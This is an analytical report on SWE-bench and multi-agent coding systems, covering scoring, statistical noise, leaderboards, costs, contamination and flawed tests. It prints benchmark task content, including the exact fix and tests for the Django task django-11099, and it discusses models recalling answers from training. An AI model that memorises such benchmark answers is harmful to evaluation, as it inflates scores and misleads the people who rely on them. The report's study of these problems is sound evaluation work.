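# Do multi-agent LLM systems raise software-engineering benchmark scores, and at what computational cost?

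## What SWE-bench measures and what counts as a multi-agent system

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Each task is a real bug report or feature request from an open-source program, and the system must change the program's code to fix the bug or add the feature. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 2,294 of these tasks from 12 Python projects. Claude 2, the best language model tested, resolved 1.96% of them. By July 2025, a 100-line program built around a language model scored 65% on a 500-task version, according to the SWE-bench website. Many developers now have several language models work on each task as a team, and report higher scores as a result. To judge those reports, readers need to know what the benchmark counts and how much scores vary by chance.

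### One task from start to finish

Robert Grosse reported a small bug in Django, a framework for building websites, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checks usernames against a pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits, underscores and a few symbols. But in Python, the closing `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username ending in a line break passed the check. Grosse proposed replacing `^` and `$` with the stricter markers `\A` and `\Z` in the two places where the pattern occurs.

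That report is now the SWE-bench task django-11099. Jimenez and colleagues looked for pull requests (proposed code changes) that a project's maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept the pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 of roughly 93,000 pull requests.

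The AI system receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository (all the project's files) from just before the human fix. It never sees the tests that will grade its work (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Across the benchmark, the average issue is 195 words long and the average repository has 438,000 lines, but the average human fix changes only about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

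Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, describe how two AI systems handled the Django task. The first looked for `validators.py` in a directory that did not exist, found the file elsewhere and changed the patterns on lines 10 and 20. It could not reproduce the bug inside Django because settings were missing, so it wrote a small script to test the new patterns alone. The patterns rejected a username with a line break, and the system submitted its edit without running Django's own tests. The log of this two-line edit was almost 99,000 characters long. The second system compared the old and new patterns, made the same edit and then ran Django's 494 authentication tests, all of which passed.

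Once the system has finished, a script resets the repository to its old state, installs it, adds the tests from the human fix, applies the system's change (its "patch") and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's tests from a later release, gives an idea of the checks for the Django bug. The code must accept "joe" and "René" but reject "o'connell" and a name with a trailing line break.

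The Django developers departed from Grosse's pattern by keeping `^` and changing only the ending, because the two opening markers behave identically here. Both AI systems changed both ends. Either version is acceptable because the tests check which usernames the code allows, not how it is written.

According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a single failing test in either group makes the whole attempt a failure. A patch that the script cannot apply also scores zero.

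### The score and the versions of the benchmark

SWE-bench's main metric is the resolution rate, the share of issues for which every hidden test passes after the system's change. A system gets the same credit for resolving an issue whether it spends ten cents or ten dollars, and whether it writes one patch or writes twenty and submits the best. This matters a lot for multi-agent systems, which tend to spend more.

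Several versions of the benchmark exist, and scores on one do not carry over to another.

| Version | Issues | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,294 | The original set, from 12 Python projects |
| Lite | 300 | More self-contained bug fixes, cheaper to run |
| Verified | 500 | Issues that human reviewers judged clear and fairly tested |
| Multilingual | 300 | 42 projects in 9 programming languages |
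| Multimodal | 480 | Issues that include images |

SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, places it among the benchmarks with harder issues that take longer to work through.

Most of the debate about agent teams concerns SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI made it with the benchmark's creators because some of the original tasks were close to impossible. In one, the hidden test passes only if the program prints a warning, word for word, that the issue never mentions. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which even one of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68% of them. With the same harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. Some model developers leave out tasks that will not run on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records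 that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks.

Most Verified tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that reviewers expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take 15 minutes to an hour. The fixes average five lines in the first group and 14 in the second. A multi-agent system therefore has little work to divide on most of these issues. If it helps, it probably does so in some other way, such as by giving the patch a second look. Brand and Denain also estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty, and they think it likely that models met these public repositories in training.

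### Agents, harnesses and teams

An agent is a language model running in a loop. On each turn, the model reads the conversation so far, chooses one action, such as searching for a file, editing a line or running a test, and gets the output back. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) formalizes this loop. The history starts as the task description, $h_0$. At step $t$, the model chooses an action based on the history, $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$; the environment returns a result, $o_t = E(\alpha_t)$; and both are appended to the history, $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$. The loop stops when the agent submits its patch or runs out of budget.

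The model rereads the whole history on every turn, so the cost grows faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of one), the history is 50,000 tokens long after 50 turns, but the model has read about 1.3 million in total. Most of that is cached input, which is text the model has already received and which providers charge less for. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, allows each attempt 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached ones.

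The language model that makes the choices is the base model. Everything around it is the harness, which many papers call the scaffold: the prompts, tools, editing commands, memory handling and stopping rules. The harness can affect scores a lot. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave a model purpose-built commands for viewing files, editing them and running tests, and reached 12.5% on the full benchmark. The best result that Jimenez and colleagues list for a model that reads a batch of retrieved files and writes one patch is 3.8%.

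A single-agent system is one agent with one continuous conversation history. A multi-agent system, or team, has two or more agents with separate histories, and some part of the system combines their work or passes it between them. A single agent can use everything it has seen until its history outgrows what the model can read, whereas team members have access to each other's work only through messages or shared files. But each member has less to reread and can start without the others' mistaken assumptions.

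Kim and colleagues sort teams into four layouts by which agents exchange messages with each other. In the table, $n$ is the number of agents, $k$ is the maximum number of steps each agent may take in a round, $r$ is the number of rounds a lead agent runs, $d$ is the number of debate rounds, and $p$ is the number of rounds in which peers exchange messages.

| Layout | Who exchanges messages | How the result comes about | Model calls, roughly |
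|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; each agent reports to a collector | The collector joins the outputs together, with no comparison or vote | $nk$ |
| Centralized | The lead agent with each subagent | The lead hands out parts, checks what comes back and assembles it | $rnk + r$ |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | The agents debate until they agree | $dnk$ |
| Hybrid | The lead with each subagent, and some subagents with each other | The lead decides, with help from side discussions | $rnk + r + p$ |

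A single agent makes about $k$ calls. On the Django task, a centralized team might have one subagent find the validators, another write a test that shows the bug and a third make the edit, while the lead agent relays file names and results among them. A decentralized team would have all three propose fixes and debate them. Either arrangement seems excessive for a two-line change but could make sense for an issue that affects several parts of a large program.

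Some common designs are close to the boundary between single-agent and multi-agent systems. An agent that rereads and corrects its own patch is still a single-agent system, because the review happens inside one conversation. Kim and colleagues treat self-reflection the same way. If the patch instead goes to a second agent that starts with an empty history, the two agents form a multi-agent system, even if both run on the same base model. A lead agent also forms a multi-agent system with the subagents it calls through its list of tools, alongside the editor and the command line.

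Parallel attempts are harder to classify. In best-of-*k*, a harness runs *k* separate attempts at the same issue, and a selector, which may be a program or another model, picks the one to submit. In an example from *$V_1$* (2026) on SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and then judged them itself. The selection method affected the result on one Django issue, where judging the patches in pairs picked a correct one, while scoring each patch alone picked one that left the faulty error message in place. But the attempts exchange no messages, and none of them builds on another. Kim and colleagues' independent layout is the closest match, though its collector does not choose between attempts. It makes most sense to count best-of-*k* as extra compute rather than teamwork. The public leaderboard does not separate the two. The SWE-bench page on Verified describes entries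 ranging from simple loops to systems with multiple attempts and reviewers.

### How much of a score is luck

An issue is either resolved or not, so a score is a proportion, like the share of heads in a run of coin tosses. If a system would resolve a fraction $p$ of a large pool of similar issues, and the test contains $n$ of them, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is

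$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 70% on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.9 points. Two scores must therefore differ by nearly 6 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the usual 5% level, and many reported gains are smaller.

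Scores on small samples are far less certain. On 20 issues, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, so it is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Kim and colleagues tested each combination of model and layout on a 20-issue subset of Verified because running the tests is expensive. The slight drops they found for all four team layouts are averages over eight models, and the individual scores mean little.

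Two systems can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same issues. Issues that both resolve or both fail add noise to each score but not to the difference between the scores, so only the issues on which the systems disagree carry information. Suppose a team and a single agent both attempt the 500 Verified issues, and the team alone resolves 40 of them while the single agent alone resolves 20. The team leads by 4 points, which would be attributed to chance if the scores were treated as independent. But if the two were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 20 would occur only a little over 1% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends question-by-question differences for the same reason.

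Even a paired test cannot detect very small gaps. If two equally able systems disagree on $m$ issues, the chance that all $m$ disagreements favour the same system is $2(1/2)^m$, which first drops below 5% at six disagreements. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) concludes that no gap smaller than $6/n$ can pass the test. That is 1.2 points on 500 issues and 30 points on 20. Real systems disagree in both directions, so the gap needed in practice is larger.

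A single system's score also varies by chance, since the same agent can resolve an issue in one run and miss it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on Verified with three models and two harnesses. The score of one setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the variation persisted even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output least random. Reducing this noise requires repeating the runs, even when systems are tested on the same issues. According to the summary of that work in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, which few developers of agent teams can afford.

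### What a higher team score can reflect

Suppose a team scores 76% on Verified, a single agent scores 70%, and a paired test over repeated runs rules out chance. The six-point difference could come from teamwork itself. A reviewer agent with a fresh history might notice a case that the agent writing the patch had dismissed, or a subagent might search part of the repository without filling the lead agent's history with irrelevant files.

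A multi-agent system's higher score could come from extra compute as easily as from the use of several agents. Four agents usually read and write several times as many tokens as one. A single agent might have gained as much from the same number of tokens, used for a higher reasoning effort (a setting that makes a model think for longer before it acts) or for several attempts and a selector that picks one. Only an equal-budget comparison, in which the single agent may use as much compute as the team, can separate the two explanations.

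A multi-agent team may also score higher because it has a newer base model or better tools. Brand and Denain note that GPT-4o resolved 23% of SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent harness and 33.2% with Agentless, a ten-point difference even though neither harness uses a team of agents. They add that some harnesses generate several solutions and pick one, so their scores may also reflect different amounts of compute. To attribute a gain to the team itself, an experimenter has to keep the model, tools and budget the same and change only how the agents work together.

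## Leaderboard records

The public SWE-bench leaderboards list agent teams and single agents side by side. Developers submit their own results and choose their own model, tools and budget, so the rankings can show which designs have reached high scores but are much less useful for working out why.

### How single agents and teams have scored

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026; first posted in June 2025) covers all 79 entries on SWE-bench Lite and all 99 on SWE-bench Verified up to July 17, 2025. Submitters do not have to explain how their systems work, so Martinez and Franch pieced the designs together from papers, blog posts, code repositories and LinkedIn. They found no description for three of the Verified entries.

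They classified each system by whether a human had set its steps in advance, how far it could depart from those steps, and whether it used no agent, one agent or several. A system with no agent is a program that calls a language model at set points and never lets the model choose the next action. The results for Verified were as follows.

| Who decides the steps | Agents | Entries | Median score | Best score |
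|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human, in a fixed sequence | None | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| A human, in a fixed sequence | One | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| A human, in a fixed sequence | Several | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| A human sets the stages, agents act freely within them | One | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| A human sets the stages, agents act freely within them | Several | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| The agents themselves | One | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
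| The agents themselves | Several | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |
| Too little information to tell | Unknown | 16 | 43.9% | 66.4% |

Multi-agent teams have a higher median score than single agents when the sequence of steps is fixed, a lower one when humans set only the stages, and about the same one when agents choose their own steps. Martinez and Franch found significant differences among the groups on Verified (p = 0.007), but only between systems with no agent and systems with at least one, so no single-agent group differed significantly from any multi-agent group. On Lite, they found no significant differences. They conclude that "no single architecture prevails." The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that teams and single agents are equally good, because two of the three team groups have only four or five entries.

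The best scores are also close. ByteDance's TRAE, which Martinez and Franch class as a multi-agent system, led Verified with 75.2%, while Anthropic's single agent running Claude 4 Opus scored 73.2%. That two-point gap is ten issues, which could easily be due to chance. TRAE also had advantages besides its number of agents. It generated candidate patches with both Claude and Gemini models and used selector agents to choose one, so much of what makes it multi-agent is repeated attempts.

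The distinction between single-agent and multi-agent groups is unclear in other places too. Refact.ai, a small company, built an agent that could call a second model to analyze a problem. Judging by the scores in the study's tables, its Lite entry (60%) is in a single-agent group and its Verified entry (74.4%) is in a multi-agent one. Moving the Verified entry out of its multi-agent group would lower that group's best score.

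Some developers have tried both designs. The company nFactorial submitted four entries to Verified, each with a different architecture. The first found the faulty code, fixed it and analyzed the result in a fixed sequence, and scored 25.8%. Martinez and Franch describe this entry as having no agents in one place and one agent in another. The second used separate agents to locate the fault, write the fix and edit the code. The third merged the locating and fixing agents because important information sometimes got lost between them. The best of the three later entries scored 49.2%, but the 23-point gain over the first cannot be attributed to the team because the design also changed in other ways.

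Warp, which makes a programming environment, tried dedicated agents for testing, planning and reasoning, but found that a single main agent gave the most consistent results and scored 71% with it. Lingxi's developers argue instead that a single long conversation fills up with old discussion, and that small specialized agents avoid this because each receives only the information it needs. Both positions are plausible, since losing information at handoffs could be the larger problem on some issues and a cluttered history on others.

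### A single agent in 100 lines

mini-SWE-agent, from the SWE-bench team, is the simplest serious competitor to these systems. Its core is a loop of about 100 lines of Python, although Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000. The model gets one tool, a command line, and must search, edit and test with ordinary commands. As *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the software's documentation, explains, each command runs independently, and the log of a run is identical to the messages that the model receives. No second agent reviews the work.

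The SWE-bench team created a "Bash Only" view of the leaderboard, in which every model runs in this harness, to compare base models on equal terms. It is now the default view of Verified. The team does not tune the harness for higher scores, but version 2 changed how it runs models. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to 0 where possible, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling and does not set the temperature. The team warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

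In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on Verified, ten points behind TRAE. That gap is weak evidence that using multiple agents helps, since Anthropic's single agent had already reached 73.2%. *What's in a Benchmark?*, a follow-up study by Martinez and Franch (2026), found that the top score on the full leaderboard had risen to 76.8% by September 18, 2025. In February 2026, mini-SWE-agent matched that score with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Willison lists Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 next in that run, at 75.8% each. By then, the highest score any developer had published, with any harness, was 80.9%.

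Scores then rose much further. As of September 1, 2026, Vals AI, an organization that runs its own model tests, reported a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Its results seem comparable to the official ones, since its score for Claude Opus 4.5 was 76.4%, within half a point of the official figure.

The official leaderboard has few recent team entries to compare with these scores. Since November 18, 2025, Verified has accepted entries only from academic teams and research institutions with open methods and peer-reviewed publications, according to *experiments by SWE-bench*, SourcePulse's summary of the submission rules. Most earlier entries came from companies.

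Still, the history of mini-SWE-agent is strong evidence that the base model matters. The best score with this simple harness rose 32 points in about 14 months, while the best team and the best single agent in July 2025 were 2 points apart. Better models did not always cost more. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5 resolved 69.0% of issues at $0.27 per issue, and the later GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 93.0% at $0.04. Some of the rise may have come from models that had seen the answers in training (discussed below), but a team built on those models would have had the same advantage.

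### What the rankings cannot separate

The clearest problem with comparing leaderboard entries is that model, harness and date change together. The systems with no agents have the lowest median partly because they include the benchmark's first baselines, which ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 and scored as little as 0.4%. The single-agent and multi-agent groups also mix old and new models. For example, the single-agent system SWE-agent has entries on Verified that scored 40.2% and 66.6%.

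Comparing only entries with the same base model helps a little to isolate the effect of using multiple agents. In the July 2025 data, no system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the 63.4% scored by AgentScope, a team whose three agents reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix in turn. However, AgentScope also made several attempts at each issue and used a second model trained to choose among them. Its lead could therefore come from the division of work among agents or from choosing among several attempts.

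Leaderboard averages also depend on which systems developers choose to submit, since submission is voluntary. Warp's multi-agent experiments are on record only because the company described them when it submitted its single agent. Other multi-agent systems that performed poorly have presumably left no trace. Selection can also lower an average. Martinez and Franch found that most of a batch of low scores submitted in August 2025 came from mini-SWE-agent running different models. These entries were meant to compare models, including weak ones, so they lower the single-agent average for reasons unrelated to the agent's design.

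Finally, the leaderboard mostly omits what each system cost to run. SourcePulse lists the patches, a description, the logs and the record of the agent's steps as mandatory files, but not a statement of cost. A reader could estimate token use from some of the logs, but not if the developer withheld the model's name. In July 2025, 18 of the 99 Verified entries gave no information about the model.

### Scores with prices attached

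Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) fills part of this gap by recording the cost of each run. It uses a 50-issue subset of Verified, which is cheaper to run. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), covers 27 runs of 14 models in two harnesses, SWE-agent and a general-purpose agent. Some models scored far lower in the general-purpose agent. For example, o4-mini scored 54% in SWE-agent and 6% in the general-purpose agent.

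The table lists five of the SWE-agent runs from HAL's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of issues resolved.

| Base model | Resolved | Total cost | Cost per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning effort | 72% | $464 | $12.89 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 54% | $259 | $9.60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | $1,331 | $53.24 |
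| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 46% | $163 | $7.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | $5 | $0.39 |

Claude Opus 4 cost eight times as much as GPT-5 and resolved two more issues, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard without prices. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the median cost of all HAL runs on this benchmark was $163, with costs ranging from $0.08 to $32 per issue. The cheapest run, which used DeepSeek R1, resolved no issues.

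Costs also vary between runs of the same system. HAL ran Claude Opus 4.1 twice in SWE-agent. One run resolved 27 of the 50 issues for $1,790, and the other resolved 34 for about $913. A developer who ran each system once could easily mistake a difference that large for the effect of a new design.

HAL's figures ignore the discount for cached input, so they overstate SWE-agent's cost, and each of the 50 issues changes a score by two points. The figures also don't measure the cost of using multiple agents, because neither harness is a multi-agent system. Here they mainly show how much a ranking by score alone can leave out. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer benchmark of command-line tasks, has a similar problem. Its leaderboard listed 101 agents when *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* collected its data, but it did not track the cost of each run in comparable detail.

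### Contamination and faulty tests

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the answers.

To study the tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that requires a detail missing from the issue. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the issue describes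 one bug, but the tests also cover two others that the human developers had fixed at the same time.

The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI's results page still lists next to the label "Flawed." In their review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain also rate the risk of contamination as high. Scores also depend on the setup around the model. Epoch AI's scores improved significantly when it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026.

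To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out details of the original fixes. All three could reproduce some of them. For the Django username bug described in the previous section, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern and the line numbers of the change when given only the task's ID. Its pattern matched the Django developers' fix, not the slightly different one proposed in the bug report.

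This kind of memory can raise a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

Claude Opus 5 resolved 485 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's run, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Recall from training is an obvious possible explanation. Better models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. The score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

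The tests can also be too lenient. Martinez and Franch cite research that found that incorrect patches that pass the tests inflate resolution rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches that had passed the automatic grader and would have rejected many of them. A reviewer agent that improves a patch may therefore not raise a system's leaderboard score, because the weaker patch would have passed too.

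### The search for a replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks, as the successor. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, that found the tests often barely checked the requested feature. In one task, about registering on a forum without an email address, the tests supplied an email address. In another, the tests required behavior caused by a bug in the original project, so a correct solution would fail.

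The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's original setup also gave agents access to a repository's full history, including the later commit with the answer. The center hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but cautioned that its fixes might not be complete.

OpenAI then ran its own audit, using AI agents and five engineers per suspect task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The agents flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks and the engineers flagged 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That score can exceed the estimated 70% of tasks that are sound because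 some of the broken ones are too easy to pass.

No single benchmark has clearly replaced SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench team has released CodeClash, in which models work toward goals instead of fixing set issues, and ProgramBench, in which they write whole programs from scratch. These larger tasks may suit teams of agents better than five-line bug fixes do, but they measure something different, so their scores can't be compared with those on Verified. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on Verified and keeps the old results as an archive.

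### What saturation does to the comparison

When a single agent resolves 97% of the issues, a multi-agent system can add at most 3 points. Halving the number of failures adds 15 points to a score of 70%, but only 1.5 points to a score of 97%. Some of the remaining issues may also depend on details that agents can't infer, such as a function name that appears in neither the issue nor the code, although more attempts give a system more chances to guess it.

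Even a large improvement is hard to detect when a single agent already resolves almost every issue. Suppose the agent resolves 485 of 500 issues, and a team resolves 10 of the 15 that the agent missed but fails 3 that the agent resolved. The team scores 98.4% and cuts the number of failures from 15 to 8. But two equally good systems would split 13 disagreements 10 to 3 or more unevenly about 9% of the time, so the difference would not be significant under the paired test from the previous section.

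Developers can restore some room for improvement by testing weaker models, and most published comparisons between teams and single agents were made when all models were weaker. Those comparisons can still show whether a team helped the model it was built on, but they are poor evidence of whether the same team would help a model that already resolves nearly every issue alone.

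## Developers' own tests of role-based teams

A leaderboard gives a team's score but not what a single agent would have scored in its place. Developers who publish a paper about their system usually make that comparison themselves. Most of the teams in these papers are role-based, meaning that each agent has a fixed job modeled on one in a human software team, such as manager, engineer or reviewer. The papers are the main evidence that dividing work by role raises scores, but their results depend heavily on the developers' choice of baseline.

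### How a role-based team handles one issue

Agyn is an open-source platform for building teams of agents. Its software-engineering team copies the way people work on GitHub, where programmers propose code changes and review each other's proposals. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes four roles. The manager decides who works next but does not work on the code. The researcher explores the repository and writes a specification of the task. The engineer changes the code, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the change.

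On the Django username bug, the work might go as follows. The manager sends the issue to the researcher, which finds the two validators that share the faulty pattern and returns a specification naming both. The manager passes the specification to the engineer, which runs the existing tests to see what passes, changes the patterns, runs the tests again and opens a pull request. The reviewer reads the changed lines and either approves the pull request or comments on particular lines, perhaps because the engineer fixed only one of the two validators. If the reviewer comments, the manager sends the engineer back to work. Nobody sets the number of rounds in advance, and the task is complete only when the reviewer approves.

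Each agent has its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the project in which it can run commands. As in the centralized layout that Kim and colleagues describe, agents exchange messages only with the manager, which could make the manager a bottleneck. At first, the manager sometimes waited for agents that had already finished, so the developers required every agent to signal when it was done.

In *MAGIS* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the manager creates one developer agent for each file that needs editing and holds a kick-off meeting, where the developers comment on the plan in turn. A quality-assurance agent then reads each change and returns it with comments until it approves the change or the rounds run out, but it never runs the code. In *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the manager picks a ready-made plan. In the standard plan, one agent writes a test that triggers the bug, a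 second narrows down where the fault is, a third edits the code and a fourth runs the tests, with each passing a summary to the next. Chen, Lin and colleagues designed four plans, one of which feeds test results back for another attempt, but they left that one out of their experiments to save money.

### The case for separate roles

The developers' most persuasive argument for role-based teams is independent checking. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) show in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* that an agent that writes both the patch and the test can miss its own mistakes. Sometimes it writes a weak test based on the one example in the issue and then a patch that handles only that example, or it writes the test after the patch, and the test merely confirms what the patch does. On one Django issue, a single agent wrongly removed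 an optimization from a database query, and its test checked the new form of the query instead of its results.

Their own team, iCAT-AGENT, is designed to prevent this by limiting what agents can see of each other's work. A validator writes its tests before seeing any patch. A patch editor receives the test result and the statements that may have caused a failure, but never the test code. On another Django issue, the single-agent harness mini-SWE-agent fixed only one of two related broken functions. iCAT-AGENT's validator tested the underlying condition and rejected partial fixes, and the team repaired both functions.

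A second argument, made in *MASAI* (Arora, Sonwane and colleagues, 2024), is that dividing the work avoids long runs that raise costs and fill the history with irrelevant material. Developers can also give each role a suitable model and a shorter list of tools. Benkovich and Valkov, for example, use a large general-purpose model for research and a smaller coding model for edits. *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (Tang and Runkler, 2026) adds that developers can upgrade one agent without changing the rest and can run several in parallel. But it also notes that current agents only imitate generic roles and lack the expertise of, say, a security auditor.

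These benefits have to outweigh the risk of an error at each handover. Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForge*, write this as a formula. Let $p$ be the chance that a single agent fails and $p_i$ the chance that agent $i$ in a chain of $n$ agents fails. If the chain succeeds only when every agent does, it beats the single agent when

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) > 1-p$$

For a five-agent chain to match a single agent that resolves 40% of issues, each agent must succeed about 83% of the time. If the single agent resolves 97%, each must succeed 99.4% of the time. This calculation underestimates teams that send work back for revision, since a later agent can repair an earlier one's mistake. But it still suggests that extra handovers become harder to justify as base models improve.

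### The systems of 2024

MAGIS, one of the first teams tested on SWE-bench, ran on GPT-4 and resolved 13.94% of 574 issues sampled from the full benchmark. GPT-4 alone, called directly to write a patch, resolved 1.74%. In both cases the model received the files that needed editing.

This eightfold gain is weak evidence for teamwork because only 13% of GPT-4's patches could be applied to the repository, compared with 97% for MAGIS, in which the developer agents write replacement code and a program turns it into a patch. Among the patches that did apply, about 13% of GPT-4's and 14% of MAGIS's resolved the issue. That comparison is rough, since the patches GPT-4 formatted correctly may have been for easier issues, but it suggests that much of the gain came from fixing a formatting problem. MAGIS also read people's comments on the original pull requests, and without them its score fell to 10.28%.

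CodeR was compared with a better baseline, the single-agent SWE-agent running the same model. With GPT-4, CodeR resolved 28.33% of SWE-bench Lite and SWE-agent resolved 18.00%. The gap is 31 of 300 issues, too many to attribute to chance. It remained when *UTBoost* (2025) re-evaluated the Lite leaderboard and lowered CodeR to 26.67% and SWE-agent to 17.33%. CodeR cost $3.09 per issue, 23% more than SWE-agent's $2.51, which seems too small a difference to explain the whole gain.

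More importantly, CodeR's agents had tools that SWE-agent lacked. They could look up similar past issues and their patches, and a fault-localization tool ranked lines of code by how often failing tests ran them. Either tool could have helped a single agent too. Aider, a command-line coding assistant, scored 26.33% on the same benchmark, solving only six fewer issues than CodeR.

Arora and colleagues report that MASAI scores 28.33% on SWE-bench Lite, while Martinez and Franch list 27.33% on Lite and 32.6% on SWE-bench Verified. MASAI has five stages, including ones that find where to edit, write the fix and rank. The ranking stage suggests that MASAI chooses among several candidate patches. If so, part of its score reflects repeated attempts.

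On the Lite leaderboard that *UTBoost* re-evaluated, HyperAgent scored 25.33% and SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23.00%. That gap is seven issues, which could easily be due to chance. Researchers also disagree about whether HyperAgent is a team. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues group it with systems in which a lead agent directs subagents, while *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists it among single-agent frameworks.

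Agentless is a useful comparison for all of these systems because it has no agents, only a fixed pipeline that locates the fault, repairs it and validates the repair. This keeps computation low because no long history builds up for the model to reread. With GPT-4o, Agentless beat SWE-agent by ten points on Verified and scored slightly above MASAI, so a gain of that size did not require a team in 2024.

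Newer models have since overtaken all these scores. Claude Opus 5's score on Verified in mini-SWE-agent is about three times MASAI's.

### Agyn's result

Benkovich and Valkov tested Agyn on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The manager and researcher agents used GPT-5, and the engineer and reviewer used GPT-5-Codex, a version specialized for coding, all at medium reasoning effort. They report that the team resolved 72.2% of the issues, though some passages of the paper give 72.4%, one issue more. In a post about the work, *Coding Agent Teams Outperform Solo Agents*, Benkovich compares this score with three others.

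| System | Base model and reasoning effort | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agyn team | GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, medium | 72.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5, high | 71.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.2, high | 71.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5, medium | 65.0% |

The lead over GPT-5.2 is two issues, too few to pass a paired test, so the result is best read as a tie.

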